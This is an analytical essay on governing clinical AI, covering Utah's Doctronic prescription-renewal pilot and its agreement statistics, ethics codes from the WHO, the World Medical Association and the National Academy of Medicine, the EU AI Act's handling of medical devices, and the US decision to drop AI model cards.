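The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lets Nolla apply to leave that stage only after its AI has agreed with the physicians at least 95% of the time, and missed no hard stops, across hundreds of cases. Doctronic's original agreement lists what the company must measure, including agreement with physicians, but sets no score that it must reach. The acne rules are better because they let an outsider check whether the system has passed. They also require that a severe adverse event be reported to regulators within 24 hours and that the whole system then return to full physician review. This can stop all the bad prescriptions that would have followed, while a doctor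 reviewing individual cases can stop only one at a time.

### The medical board's objections

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, having learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. In the board's view, a patient who skips these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

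The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The state's main reason for continuing was that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot was already operating "safely at the standard of care".

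The state could fairly cite prior review in defence of the current phase, but the board was objecting to a programme designed to remove that review. If prior review is what makes the pilot safe, the state needs a different argument for the later phases.

The board's criticism led to changes. In May, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and both flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine, have since come off the formulary. The office also proposed stricter conditions for drugs it kept. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for example, the chatbot would have to ask about bleeding, recent neurological decline and planned surgery, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. New proposals now go to a working group of the medical board and to outside evaluators.

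The board's members still had a more basic complaint. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June 18, the physician assistant James Sutton said that the discussion had started with how to do this, not whether to do it. A representative of the national federation of state medical boards said at the same meeting that the federation's guidance covers AI as a tool that assists a clinician, and that the federation had no guidance for autonomous AI.

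Utah met part of Green's standard. It published the agreement and consulted clinicians, but the public had no chance to approve the pilot before it began, and nobody had to show that the reviewing physicians would catch the AI's errors. A defender could reply that regulators need some way to gather that evidence, and that a period of full review is a cautious one. Aaron told KUER he worried that the pilot's methods were too weak to yield reliable data. If so, patients would bear the risk of an experiment from which regulators learned little.

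Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that backed the board's call for suspension, warned that physician supervision could become a rubber stamp in busy settings. This criticism also applies to the prior review that the group wants to keep. To guard against rubber-stamping, the group proposes requiring records of when clinicians step in, override or reject an output, so that a regulator can see whether they are actually reviewing the outputs. Green could accept these records as a partial test, though they don't show whether the overrides were right.

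### The results so far

Doctronic's pilot received 2,317 refill requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. The figures come from data the company gave the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data and KUER published them on October 22, according to Nonalgorithmic. The other requests were not necessarily AI failures. Some patients may have asked for a drug that wasn't on the formulary, or given up, and the software is supposed to send difficult cases to a doctor.

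The company reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. According to Fierce Healthcare's account of the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second physician. The 97% is the share of cases in which at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate.

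The chance that a doctor would agree with the AI was 91%, not 97%. The higher figure counts a case as agreement if either physician approves, which can only raise the score. This is defensible because doctors differ among themselves and one cautious reviewer may be wrong. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presented reviewers as agreeing with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But a regulator could just as well count any objection as a warning, which would make the score 91%.

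According to Nonalgorithmic, there were 13 renewals in which reviewers flagged a safety concern and both physicians disagreed with the AI. How worrying this is depends on how many renewals they reviewed. If the 13 are the remaining 3% from the company's 97% figure, the total would be roughly 430. This estimate is uncertain because the two figures may cover different periods, but it is consistent with the AI having completed fewer than 600 renewals.

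Not all 13 disagreements were necessarily dangerous. In a status report about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the disagreements reported by then as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. But Doctronic supplied those analyses, and its own doctors did the reviews. The state has since asked 10 volunteer clinicians to check the company's figures.

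Physicians also found the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription and passed the decision to them. Such caution takes up doctors' time and may delay treatment, but in a new system it is safer than approving too readily. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

If a group of medicines needs 250 completed renewals to advance, at most two groups could have qualified by the end of September, because there had been fewer than 600 renewals. The agreement's initial term ended in October 2026, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open to patients in November, so the office has presumably extended the agreement.

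### What agreement with doctors does not measure

A high agreement rate is reassuring evidence that the software will not behave bizarrely, but much weaker evidence that patients are safe. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, told the medical board's chair that such rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

A doctor reviewing an AI's decision can make the same mistake as the AI if both rely on the same information. Suppose a woman takes chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure. A hospital test last month showed that her potassium was dangerously low, but she tells the chatbot that she feels well and doesn't mention the test. The AI recommends renewal, and the reviewing physician reads the same conversation and agrees. Their agreement counts in the system's favour even though the decision is harmful. Doctronic's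 figures have this weakness because the physicians judged the renewals on the information that the AI had gathered.

Physicians may also agree with the AI too readily. In the first phase, they review renewals the AI has already recommended, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate. The company could test this by asking some physicians to decide before they see the AI's answer.

Agreement rates also give all errors the same weight. A system that differed from doctors in 3% of cases over whether to give 60 or 90 days of allergy tablets would score the same as one that wrongly renewed blood thinners in 3% of cases. And where doctors disagree with each other 9% of the time, no system can agree with all of them, so an AI that was better than the average doctor might score no higher than an average one.

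Patients care about what happens after the renewal. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of, but a patient who collapses at home may go to a hospital where staff don't know about the company. "No adverse events" could therefore mean that nobody was harmed or that nobody told Doctronic. A better test would follow patients for several months and compare their hospital visits, blood pressure and missed doses with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. About three months after the service began, the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

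### How much a clean record can prove

Even perfect results in the first phase would not rule out serious errors, because 250 cases is a small number. If a system makes a serious error in 1.2% of renewals, or about one in 83, the chance that it makes none in 250 renewals is (1 − 0.012)^250, or about 5%.

Statisticians call 1.2% the upper 95% confidence bound. A handy approximation, the "rule of three", gives it as 3 divided by the number of clean cases:

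- 100 clean cases: 3%
- 250 clean cases: 1.2%
- 1,000 clean cases: 0.3%
- 30,000 clean cases: 0.01%

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But a regulator who has seen only 250 cases without a serious error can't rule out a rate of 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. After 1,000 such cases, the bound would still be equivalent to 300 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

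These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 apparently clean cases are compatible with a true rate of about 2.4%. The calculation also treats each case as independent, but Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third drug. The 250 prescriptions may therefore come from far fewer than 250 people, so they provide less information than 250 independent cases would. And if the company tunes the software to approve more cases, the earlier record comes from a different version of the system.

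Reviewing 1,000 more cases in the second phase would narrow the range considerably, but accounts of that phase differ. The agreement requires physicians to review every renewal after it is sent, while Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10%. That sample would be only 100 cases, which would raise the bound back to 3%.

Sampling in the third phase is even slower at finding rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month, physicians check 100 of them, and 0.3% contain a serious error. Three patients a month would receive a seriously wrong renewal, but in about 74% of months the physicians would find none of these errors. They would need about ten months to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

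Staged autonomy can still be reasonable. Doctors prescribe without passing a test of 30,000 clean cases, and requiring one for every drug would keep software out of clinics that have nothing else. But the case counts in Utah's agreements can reveal only fairly common failures. Protection against rare, serious failures has to come mainly from the choice of drugs, the hard stops, and reliable reporting of harm. These protections work best while the tasks stay narrow. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that most of the drugs in the pilot are low risk, but warned of scope creep. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe, but 250 clean renewals of blood-pressure tablets would provide very little evidence about its safety with injectable drugs.

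## The case for ethical rules written for healthcare

Some rules in Utah's acne pilot, such as the hard stop for pregnant patients, can't be derived from general AI principles alone. The hard stop serves the principle that AI should be safe, but nobody could write it without knowing the harm that acne drugs can do. Supporters of healthcare-specific rules think the same is true across medical ethics. They accept the general principles, but think clinicians, hospitals and developers can't act on them until someone spells out what they require in patient care.

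### Medicine's principles without its institutions

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt (2019) compared medicine with AI development to explain why principles might work in medicine but fail in AI development. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or similar statements for AI, and a review had found that many resembled the four principles of medical ethics. The European Union's expert group, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it gave a particular result.

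According to Mittelstadt, AI developers lack four things that help doctors act on such principles: a shared aim backed by duties to the patient, long-established professional norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and ways to hold people accountable. Without these, a company can promise fairness without giving anything up, then decide for itself what fairness means.

Mittelstadt, writing about AI in every sector, recommended guidelines for particular sectors but did not propose a healthcare code. His comparison supports such a code only if AI used in medicine benefits from medicine's existing institutions, and it does so only partly.

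Doctors have a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the patient's interests ahead of their own. The Council of Europe report on AI and the doctor-patient relationship includes fiduciary duties as part of that relationship. Employees of a software company owe their main duty to its shareholders. Engineers at such a company might decide how suspicious a region of a CT scan must look before their program flags it as a possible bleed. A low threshold catches more bleeds but interrupts radiologists with more false alarms. The engineers' choice affects the patient, but unlike the radiologist who uses the program, they do not owe the patient loyalty.

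The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to close this gap in its 2021 guidance, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, has since republished. In ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), the WHO's experts argue that programmers who design AI for clinical tasks should accept the same ethical obligations as health workers. Medicine has managed a similar problem with drugs, which private companies develop. Mittelstadt points out that strict regulation stops these companies from sacrificing patients to profit. So developers need not become fiduciaries, but a code that addresses only clinicians would miss some of the most important decisions.

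Professional norms take a long time to develop. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Respect for patients' autonomy came later, partly in response to scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Software engineers have codes too, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical. Medicine's norms on consent and confidentiality also apply when clinicians use AI, but norms about AI are much newer, and the World Medical Association replaced its first statement on AI after only six years.

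The strongest argument for healthcare-specific rules is the gap in methods. Suppose a skin-cancer program catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless spots, in light-skinned and dark-skinned patients alike. If 100 of 1,000 light-skinned patients have cancer, the program flags 90 people correctly and 90 wrongly. If only 20 of 1,000 dark-skinned patients have cancer, it flags 18 correctly and 98 wrongly. A flag is therefore right half the time in the first group but only about 16% of the time in the second.

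The program finds cancer equally well in both groups, but a flagged patient with dark skin is much more likely to have a needless biopsy. A stricter threshold for dark-skinned patients would reduce that difference, but the program would then miss more of their cancers. Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people can reasonably disagree about what it requires, but a dermatology department still has to choose a threshold. It knows how much worse a missed melanoma is than a biopsy, it can take the question to an ethics committee, and other departments can follow or criticise its decision. Mittelstadt notes that doctors seldom reason directly from high-level principles. They work within hospital policies and compare new cases with old ones.

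Research on professional codes supports his emphasis on accountability. One meta-analysis he cites found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Another study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. An engineer expelled from the ACM can usually carry on working, unlike a doctor who loses their licence.

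This evidence supports enforcement, though, rather than healthcare codes as such. The World Medical Association doesn't license doctors, so its statement on AI has force only where a national authority adopts it. The WHO's guidance isn't binding either. General rules have also become stronger since 2019, because the EU's AI Act now places legal duties on developers. Healthcare's remaining advantage is that licensing boards, courts and hospital committees already exist and could enforce a code on clinicians if they had one.

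### What the documents require

Three general documents have been especially influential. The EU expert group published its guidelines in 2019. That May, the 36 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted principles that carry a political commitment but are not legally binding. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, followed with a recommendation in 2021.

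The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) adds to the organization's 2021 guidance by covering large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other data and produce several kinds of output. The World Medical Association issued a statement on behalf of doctors in 2025. The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) is a framework for the whole US health sector, built around six commitments, such as "ensure equity" and "monitor performance".

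| | General guidelines | WHO guidance, 2021 and 2024 | World Medical Association | National Academy of Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Governments and anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI | Governments, developers, hospitals and clinicians | Physicians first, with shares for hospitals, developers, insurers and regulators | Eight groups, each with its own contribution |
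| Consent | People should know when they are dealing with AI | Valid informed consent, with no loss of essential services for anyone who withholds it | Patients should know AI's role where possible; "consent for governance" where the technology is too complex | Disclosure statements that patients can understand |
| Refusal of AI | The EU group wants a human alternative where fundamental rights require it | Patients may refuse | Patients may refuse and request human-only assessment, where feasible | Not among the six commitments |
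| Clinical evidence | Systems should be accurate, reliable and safe | Randomised trials, not only tests on existing data | Real-world validation before widespread use | Standard measures of quality, safety and health outcomes |
| Oversight | Human oversight; UNESCO reserves final treatment decisions for humans | Humans keep control of medical decisions; independent audits follow release | A physician reviews every output | Local governance bodies and continued monitoring |
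| Upkeep of skills | Training for workers whose jobs AI changes | Training in how to avoid automation bias | Refresher training and procedures for working without AI | Retraining for work with AI |
| Confidentiality | Privacy and data protection | Explicit consent for secondary uses of health data | Safeguards for patients' data and for data about clinicians | Data governance that respects patients' privacy |
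| Redress | Ways to challenge a result | Compensation, sanctions where necessary, and a guarantee of non-repetition | Patients may dispute AI recommendations, including those that insurers use | Not among the six commitments |

UNESCO's recommendation shows that a general document can contain a rule for healthcare. It covers AI in every sector, but in a passage on health, UNESCO asks governments to ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Supporters of healthcare-specific rules can answer that UNESCO had to write a separate passage on health to include this rule, which is largely what they want.

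Parts of the healthcare documents only repeat general language that a bank could adopt almost unchanged. The World Medical Association wants AI to put human needs above technical performance and to limit its environmental impact. The WHO also asks for energy efficiency, and the National Academy of Medicine's first commitment is to "advance humanity".

Other parts make sense only in medicine. The WHO's call for randomised trials is one, because a program that does well on stored scans may not help patients once busy doctors are using it. The ITU edition of the 2021 guidance also gives health ministries a duty to provide treatment after AI-based testing has confirmed a disease. If a region used AI to screen thousands of people for diabetic eye damage but had nobody who could treat it, many of those people would gain little except worry, even if the program were accurate, fair and transparent.

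The 2024 guidance adds duties for the organisations that deploy these models. A hospital should not use a model if it knows that the training data make the model unsuitable for its patients, and warnings about known risks should not be in fine print. The World Health Organization suggests that consumer law could stop models from using phrases such as "I think" or "I suggest", because such phrases encourage people to see the software as human. A patient who believes that a chatbot has thought about her symptoms may be less likely to see a doctor.

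### Five additions from the World Medical Association

The World Medical Association's 2025 statement contains some of the most specific clauses. Five of them either have no close equivalent in the general guidelines or go well beyond what those guidelines require.

The World Medical Association wants patients to be able to ask for human-only assessment where feasible. If patients can't avoid AI because it is built into a hospital's systems, the association wants their data to remain "anonymous and non-traceable". That might satisfy a patient who is worried about privacy, but it doesn't help one who doubts that the software works on people like her. A hospital can also hardly treat a patient if it can't trace her data back to her. The association's statement doesn't specify who decides what is feasible either. A hospital that has replaced one of its two mammogram readers with software might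 say that it no longer has anyone to do the second reading.

"Consent for governance" applies when patients can't realistically understand the technology. They may then place "justified trust" in physicians, institutions and regulators to protect them. This is sensible up to a point, since people agree to an anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain, and most would rather know that someone competent has checked a program than have neural networks explained to them. But trust is justified only if someone does the checking. A patient at a hospital that never audits its software has consented to governance that doesn't exist, and she has no way of finding out. The clause would protect her better if the hospital had to tell her who oversees the program and when they last reviewed it.

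Under the third addition, hospitals should have documented plans for working without AI when it is unavailable, and should keep clinicians' skills fresh through simulation and other training. The EU expert group also wants a fallback plan, under which a system in difficulty might hand over to a human operator. That plan relies on the operator still being able to do the work, whereas the medical clause also guards against deskilling.

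The World Medical Association's statement also limits how hospitals may use data about clinicians. Clinical software can record keystrokes, voices, prescribing patterns and the time a doctor spends on each case. Under the statement, hospitals may use data that identify a clinician only for purposes the clinician knows about and has agreed to, and may not use them to punish people or set unrealistic quotas. These limits matter for oversight because a doctor who expects trouble for disagreeing with the software too often will learn to agree with it.

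But the same data can reveal a doctor who approves every output within two seconds. Public Citizen wants records of overrides for that reason, and the World Medical Association also wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to final decisions. Its statement permits agreed uses of the data for quality improvement, so a hospital could spot the problem and offer training. If the doctor kept approving outputs that quickly, the ban on penalties would seem to protect the doctor while leaving patients at risk. An exception for serious risks to patients would fix this, provided someone independent of the doctor's managers decided when it applied.

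Finally, nobody should have to use AI as a condition of holding a licence, taking part in a health programme or receiving payment. The clause protects clinicians from an insurer that would pay only for AI-assisted scans because they are cheaper. It could also protect a clinician who refuses a tool that would save lives. The WHO's experts acknowledge in the ITU edition that leaving a decision to humans when machines perform better can cause avoidable illness and death. A flat ban on compulsion is reasonable while the evidence for most tools is thin, but it is harder to defend for a tool with strong trial results, since medicine doesn't usually let doctors opt out of safety measures that work. Clauses like this one show that a professional body writes rules partly in its members' interests, which is a reason for patients and other professions to help write them.

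### An AI-suggested cancer treatment

An example shows how much difference a healthcare rule can make. A 61-year-old pianist has had surgery for colon cancer that had spread to nearby lymph nodes. A program suggests chemotherapy with capecitabine and oxaliplatin. Adding oxaliplatin makes the cancer less likely to return, but it can leave lasting numbness in the fingers. His oncologist can't tell how the program weighed the benefit against the risk.

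If the only rule is "be transparent", the developer can publish a technical report on its training data, the hospital can add a sentence about AI to its privacy notice, and the oncologist can mention that the department uses modern software. All three can then claim to have been transparent, even though the pianist may still not know that a program proposed the drug that threatens his playing.

The EU guidelines are more precise than the bare principle but don't help him much. They require that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and he is talking to a doctor. They also support a right to an explanation when AI significantly affects someone's life, but he can ask for one only if he knows AI was involved.

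The healthcare documents come much closer to telling the oncologist what to do. A case study in the ITU edition, by three legal scholars, concerns a doctor whose hospital's AI recommends a drug and a dose for reasons the doctor doesn't understand. Taken together with the rest of the WHO guidance and the World Medical Association statement, it gives her roughly these instructions:

- Find out how the developer validated the program, and whether this patient falls within the range where it gives reliable results.
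- Tell him from the outset that a program suggested the treatment, what it is for, and whether anyone can explain its reasoning.
- Describe its known weaknesses and how her own review protects him.
- Explain what data the program uses and who else receives them.
- Let him refuse the program's involvement and have a human-only assessment, if the hospital can provide one.

She then makes her own recommendation, since the physician-in-the-loop rule gives her final authority. Discussing the program also gives the pianist a reason to mention his hands. If he would accept a somewhat higher risk of recurrence to protect them, capecitabine alone may suit him better.

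The instructions still have gaps. The case study leaves open whether the doctor has a legal duty to disclose the AI's role. Elsewhere in the guidance, the WHO's experts say that there is no precedent for seeking patients' consent to the use of a technology in diagnosis or treatment, and that hospitals are unlikely to volunteer the information. They also find no clear rules for deciding which is right when a doctor's judgment differs from an AI's output. The oncologist knows that the decision is hers, but not how much weight to give the program's suggestion. To judge that, she needs evidence about this program in patients like hers, which no code of ethics can provide.

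### Whether healthcare codes are any less vague

Critics can fairly object that healthcare codes are often as vague as the general ones. The National Academy of Medicine calls its principles and commitments "intentionally high level". In more detailed advice, it tells developers to embrace "a people-centered approach", which an inspector would find hard to verify. The World Medical Association qualifies several patients' rights with "where possible" or "where feasible". In the WHO's 2021 guidance, human oversight may vary with the risk but should always be "meaningful".

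The academy replies that it never meant the code to be the last step. It borrows a leadership model called "Tight-Loose-Tight", in which leaders first agree on common goals, hospitals and companies then work out how to meet them locally, and common measures finally show who has succeeded. On this view, a vague code is useful because it keeps hundreds of organisations from working toward different goals. Medicine has long worked in a similar way. The standard of care relies on the vague word "reasonable", but courts apply it every day because they can draw on expert witnesses and earlier cases.

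The reply is good where the later steps exist, but many of them don't yet exist for clinical AI. The National Academy of Medicine's priorities for action include standard measures of bias, quality and safety, and incentives for independent certification. Until these exist, a hospital can adopt the code, interpret it loosely and report that it complies. Mittelstadt's criticism of AI companies would then also apply to the hospital.

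Some clauses are also vaguer than others, and a practical test is whether an outsider could tell that someone had broken the rule. The World Medical Association's call to preserve "the human connection" fails this test. Its failover clause passes, because an inspector can ask to see the written procedure and the date of the last drill. The clause against compulsion also passes, because an outsider can check whether an insurer's payment terms require AI. The right to human-only assessment fails as it stands, but it would pass if each hospital had to publish a list of the services it can't provide without AI, with a reason for each.

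## The case for general AI law or existing medical law

A precise, enforceable rule can still be a bad one if another law already covers the same problem or if its burdens outweigh its benefits. People oppose new AI rules for healthcare for three reasons. Some want a general AI law to set minimum duties for every sector. Others think the laws on medical devices, licensing and malpractice already cover AI in medicine. A third group thinks extra rules cost too much and keep useful tools from patients. The three groups are often allies, though they want quite different laws.

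### The best case for each objection

Supporters of a general law can point out that patients encounter AI in places that medical rules don't reach. In a letter to the federal government, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes software that predicted which patients at the University of California San Francisco would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book them. Clinics double-booked poor and marginalised patients more often. The software didn't diagnose or treat anyone, so a code for clinical AI could easily leave it out, but a general law against discriminatory software could cover it. A general law also makes it harder for each industry to negotiate weaker terms. Its supporters can accept that medicine needs more detailed rules and leave those to technical standards.

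Those who favor relying on existing medical law argue that a law doesn't have to mention AI to govern it. A licensing board can discipline a doctor who prescribes carelessly, whether the bad advice came from software or a textbook. An injured patient can sue, and the standard of care changes as medical practice changes, without new legislation. These laws already have courts and penalties behind them. A separate AI code might also contradict them, so that a doctor who followed the code could still breach the standard of care.

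Each of these laws has gaps, however. Software does not hold a licence that can be revoked, and patients sue for malpractice only after they are injured and suspect a mistake. Device law can let products onto the market with little evidence that they help patients. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared AI devices.

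The objection that new rules are a burden is strongest when a tool works well. Suppose a program would prevent 100 deaths a year and a new rule delays it by six months. The delay leads to 50 deaths that the program would have prevented, so the rule has to save at least 50 lives to be justified. Nobody can identify the people who died because of the delay, so regulators may give those deaths too little weight. Paperwork is also harder for small companies than for large ones, which can leave hospitals with fewer suppliers. But this argument assumes that the program works, and some of the rules that cause delay exist to test whether it does.

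### Europe keeps both sets of rules

The EU had to choose between these positions when it amended the AI Act in 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that under the Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before it goes on sale. Most AI devices need this assessment. A company that sells software for finding bleeds on CT scans must therefore comply with the EU's device regulations and, once the high-risk duties apply, the AI Act.

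MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, wanted the EU to apply any high-risk AI requirements through the device regulations alone. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that those regulations already have rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that adding the AI Act's duties "does not raise the bar" but adds complexity and may delay patients' access to new technology.

The EU's institutions disagreed about this during negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act. The European Commission wanted to keep the Act's duties for devices but delay them until technical standards were ready. The European Parliament supported the industry and proposed moving the device regulations from Section A of the Act's Annex I, where the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where most AI requirements come through the product's own law. The Council,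 which represents the member states' governments, wanted the Act and the device regulations to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed in the agreement of May 7, 2026.

Makers of industrial machinery did get the move to Section B, and MedTech Europe attributes this to sustained pressure from Germany. If that is right, bargaining may explain why machines and medical devices are treated differently as much as any principle about which products need a general AI law.

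The amendments are now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and they set two new dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, instead of August 2, 2026, for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists by their use. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later.
- **August 2, 2028**, instead of August 2, 2027, for high-risk AI in products with their own EU safety law, including medical devices.

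Until August 2028, patients will depend mainly on medical device law for protection from faulty AI devices. This helps the case for existing law, since general minimum rules protect nobody until they apply. But industry also had reason to welcome the delay, so it is weak evidence that the general duties are unnecessary.

The World Medical Association, which represents doctors, and MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, both want rules made for healthcare, but for opposite reasons. The doctors want duties that general law lacks, such as physician review of every AI output, while the manufacturers want general duties to apply to them only through the medical law they already know how to follow. A politician who promises "healthcare-specific AI rules" could therefore mean rules that are stricter or looser than general law.

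The extent of overlap between the two regimes is partly a factual question. A maker of CT software already assesses risks, keeps technical files and monitors its product after sale, so repeating this work in another format would help nobody. Overlap is less obvious for the AI Act's duties on training data and human oversight. The device regulations date from 2017 and cover everything from bandages to pacemakers, so they weren't designed around software that learns from past patients' data.

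Under the amended Act, the Commission may limit an AI Act duty where the device regulations contain an equivalent AI-specific requirement. If MedTech Europe is right, the Commission should be able to limit most of the duties without lowering protection. Any duty it can't limit this way is one that device law lacks. The Commission must also ask standards bodies for unified standards, so that companies can comply with both laws by following one set. These measures reduce double paperwork while keeping the duties, so they are a better answer to duplication than removing devices from the Act.

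The dispute will continue in the revision of the device regulations. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make those regulations the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. High-risk status depends on outside assessment, so if the revision let more software makers certify their own products, those products would also be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties.

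### The end of the AI model card

In the United States, the argument was about an existing healthcare rule. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies the software that hospitals use for patients' records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey cited by ONC (2025), 96% of hospitals had certified software.

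From January 2025, developers of certified software had to provide a "model card" for each predictive tool they supplied with it, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The card works like a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 required items, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and its known risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's output and the uses it was unsuitable for.

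In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the cards, less than a year after they became compulsory. The California letter, which opposed the change, lists ONC's four reasons. ONC said most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards, and it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. It also said that the expected savings and benefits had not appeared, that oversight was uneven because other healthcare technology companies didn't have to provide cards, and that removing the burden would encourage innovation.

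The final rule, known as HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had retreated from much of its proposal. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had planned to remove. It still dropped the model cards and a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both changes take effect on December 28.

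A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC had misjudged who reads the cards. A doctor on a night shift won't study a sepsis alert's training data, but the hospital committee that decides whether to buy the alert should. The committee could later use the card to compare the developer's promises with the tool's performance.

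Evidence from California suggests that hospitals need this information. In 2022 the state's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in commercial software. Many relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how the tools worked. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The survey is weaker evidence, because people who join such a group probably care about transparency already, and someone can value a label without reading it.

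In a well-known case from the letter, hospitals across the country chose patients for extra care using a program that treated past medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients often had less access to care, so their costs were lower and they looked healthier than they were. A doctor who saw only a risk score would have had little chance of noticing the error. A card that described the output as "predicted cost" would have given a purchasing committee a reason to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

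The government's figures are little help in judging whether the cards were worth their cost, because they are totals that don't separate out the cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, for the whole rule. The health department, HHS, had expected the much broader proposal to save $1.53 billion. So either the 20 criteria ONC decided to keep cost almost nothing, or the method of estimation changed.

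Some of the work saved may also shift to hospitals. Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand the same 31 items in their contracts. Suppose a developer needs 500 hours to document a tool once for everyone. If 200 hospitals each spend 20 hours obtaining and checking the same information, they spend 4,000 hours in total. A large hospital system may have enough bargaining power to get this information, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

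ONC also argued that safety is the FDA's job and that a federal rule already forbids discrimination. This argument from existing law works for tools that the FDA reviews. But Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the tools inside medical records fall outside that review, which leaves the discrimination rule as their only federal minimum standard. The card duplicated very little existing regulation for those tools. ONC's complaint about uneven oversight is fair, but requiring cards from every company that sells predictive tools to hospitals would also have solved it.

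ONC's best argument is that few clinicians used the cards, so they were a waste of money. A shorter card written for purchasing committees might have kept most of the benefit at a lower cost. California similarly suggested revising the requirement.

### Whether physician review protects doctors

Critics also charge that doctors' associations wrote the rules requiring physician review to protect doctors' income and status. At an illustrative $150 an hour for a doctor's time, two-minute checks of 100,000 prescription renewals cost $500,000, and that expense continues however good the software becomes. The rules also keep doctors in charge, since software that may only advise can't replace the person it advises. The American Medical Association has long resisted letting nurses practise without physician supervision, which gives critics some reason to suspect the same motive here.

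Doctors can answer that having a motive doesn't make their argument wrong, and that the other side has motives too. A company that sells automated renewals makes more money once it can stop paying doctors to check them. Many doctors would also be glad to stop handling refill requests, and final responsibility gives them the risk of a lawsuit as well as authority. Medical licensing also limits competition, but most people accept it because patients can't easily judge whether someone is competent to treat them.

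This answer is a stronger argument for review than for requiring that the reviewer be a physician. That requirement excludes nurses who may legally prescribe the same drug on their own. A rule that protects patients should also be relaxed if good evidence shows that review adds nothing. The American Medical Association's October framework allows for that, but the World Medical Association's rule doesn't specify any result that would justify relaxing it.

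### Which objections reach medical ethics

Most of the European argument was about paperwork. A doctor could support every clause of the World Medical Association's statement and still agree with MedTech Europe that a manufacturer shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. Merging two assessments of a program that reads CT scans doesn't reduce patients' protection.

The objection that new rules would duplicate existing law applies to a few ethical duties. Medical law already protects confidentiality, so a new code that repeats this duty for AI adds little. But device law regulates products and doesn't give a patient the right to refuse one and ask for a human-only assessment. Approval of a program also doesn't oblige a hospital to keep its staff able to work without it. These duties would be new, so anyone who opposes them has to argue that they are unwise.

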